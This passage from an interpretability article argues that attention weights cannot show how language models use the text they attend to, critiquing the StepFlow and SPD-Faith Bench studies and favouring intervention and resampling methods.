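Other arguments for a causal reading are weaker. Xu and colleagues say that StepFlow works best in the layers where they found the problem, but they report no test of applying it only to other layers. The wider bands they tested still included those layers and did slightly worse. They also found that 72% of the errors StepFlow corrected involved a forgotten premise or an intermediate result that the model failed to carry forward. Without knowing how common such errors were before the correction, we can't tell whether StepFlow is more likely to correct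 them than other errors.

The attention change also doesn't quite match the diagnosis that the model ignores its earlier steps. While the model reasons, the change shifts attention from all of the reasoning, including those steps, to the question, which would make that problem slightly worse.

Even the paper's main example is puzzling, because the printed reasoning doesn't support the answer. The question asks for a ratio of temperatures, with options of about 0.69, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.57. The ordinary model derives an expression equal to 0.83 but picks 0.69. With StepFlow, the model calculates 0.833 but picks 0.75, which the paper counts as correct.

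### When attention finds the right text

Even when attention weights identify the text a model used, they may not show what the model did with it.

Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, asked vision-language models to describe the differences between two nearly identical images. In some failures, the model placed almost no attention on the changed part of the image and seems to have guessed. In others, the attention map highlighted the right region, but the model described it wrongly. They give examples but no count, so we don't know how common this is.

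Lv and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a sign that the model makes up an explanation that overrides the visual input, but other causes are possible. An attention head can find an object by its position and retrieve something other than its colour, because the features that set the weight can differ from those in the value. A later block can also alter the information. Lv and colleagues compared each block's input with its output and found that attention blocks looked similar in faithful and unfaithful responses, but feed-forward blocks changed the vectors much more in the unfaithful ones. This is consistent with an error that arises after attention, although it doesn't show that the larger change caused the wrong description.

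In text, too, a link between two passages doesn't show how the model used one to produce the other. The head that attended to 27, 21 and 25 yards would be just as useful if the question had asked for the longest field goal, so its weights alone don't show which number the model should choose. In the hexadecimal problem, masking showed that a late sentence about leading zeros depended on the early step in which the model decided to recheck its guess of 20. The late sentence explains why 20 is wrong, but a strong link between the two sentences could equally mean that the model had accepted the guess.

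A strong link doesn't mean the reasoning is sound either. In one response that Xu and colleagues examined, the model dropped an absolute value in its third step and then built the next three steps on that mistake.

Choosing better attention heads can't show how a model used a piece of text, because the weights don't contain that information. An experimenter can find out what a model did with a number by changing it and seeing how the answer changes. Resampling also helps, because it shows whether a sentence makes a later step more or less likely. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, Bogdan and colleagues found that a sentence summing up the 4s made a later recheck of those 4s less likely by 0.22, while the sentence stating the final difference made the same recheck more likely by 0.23. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish these opposite effects.
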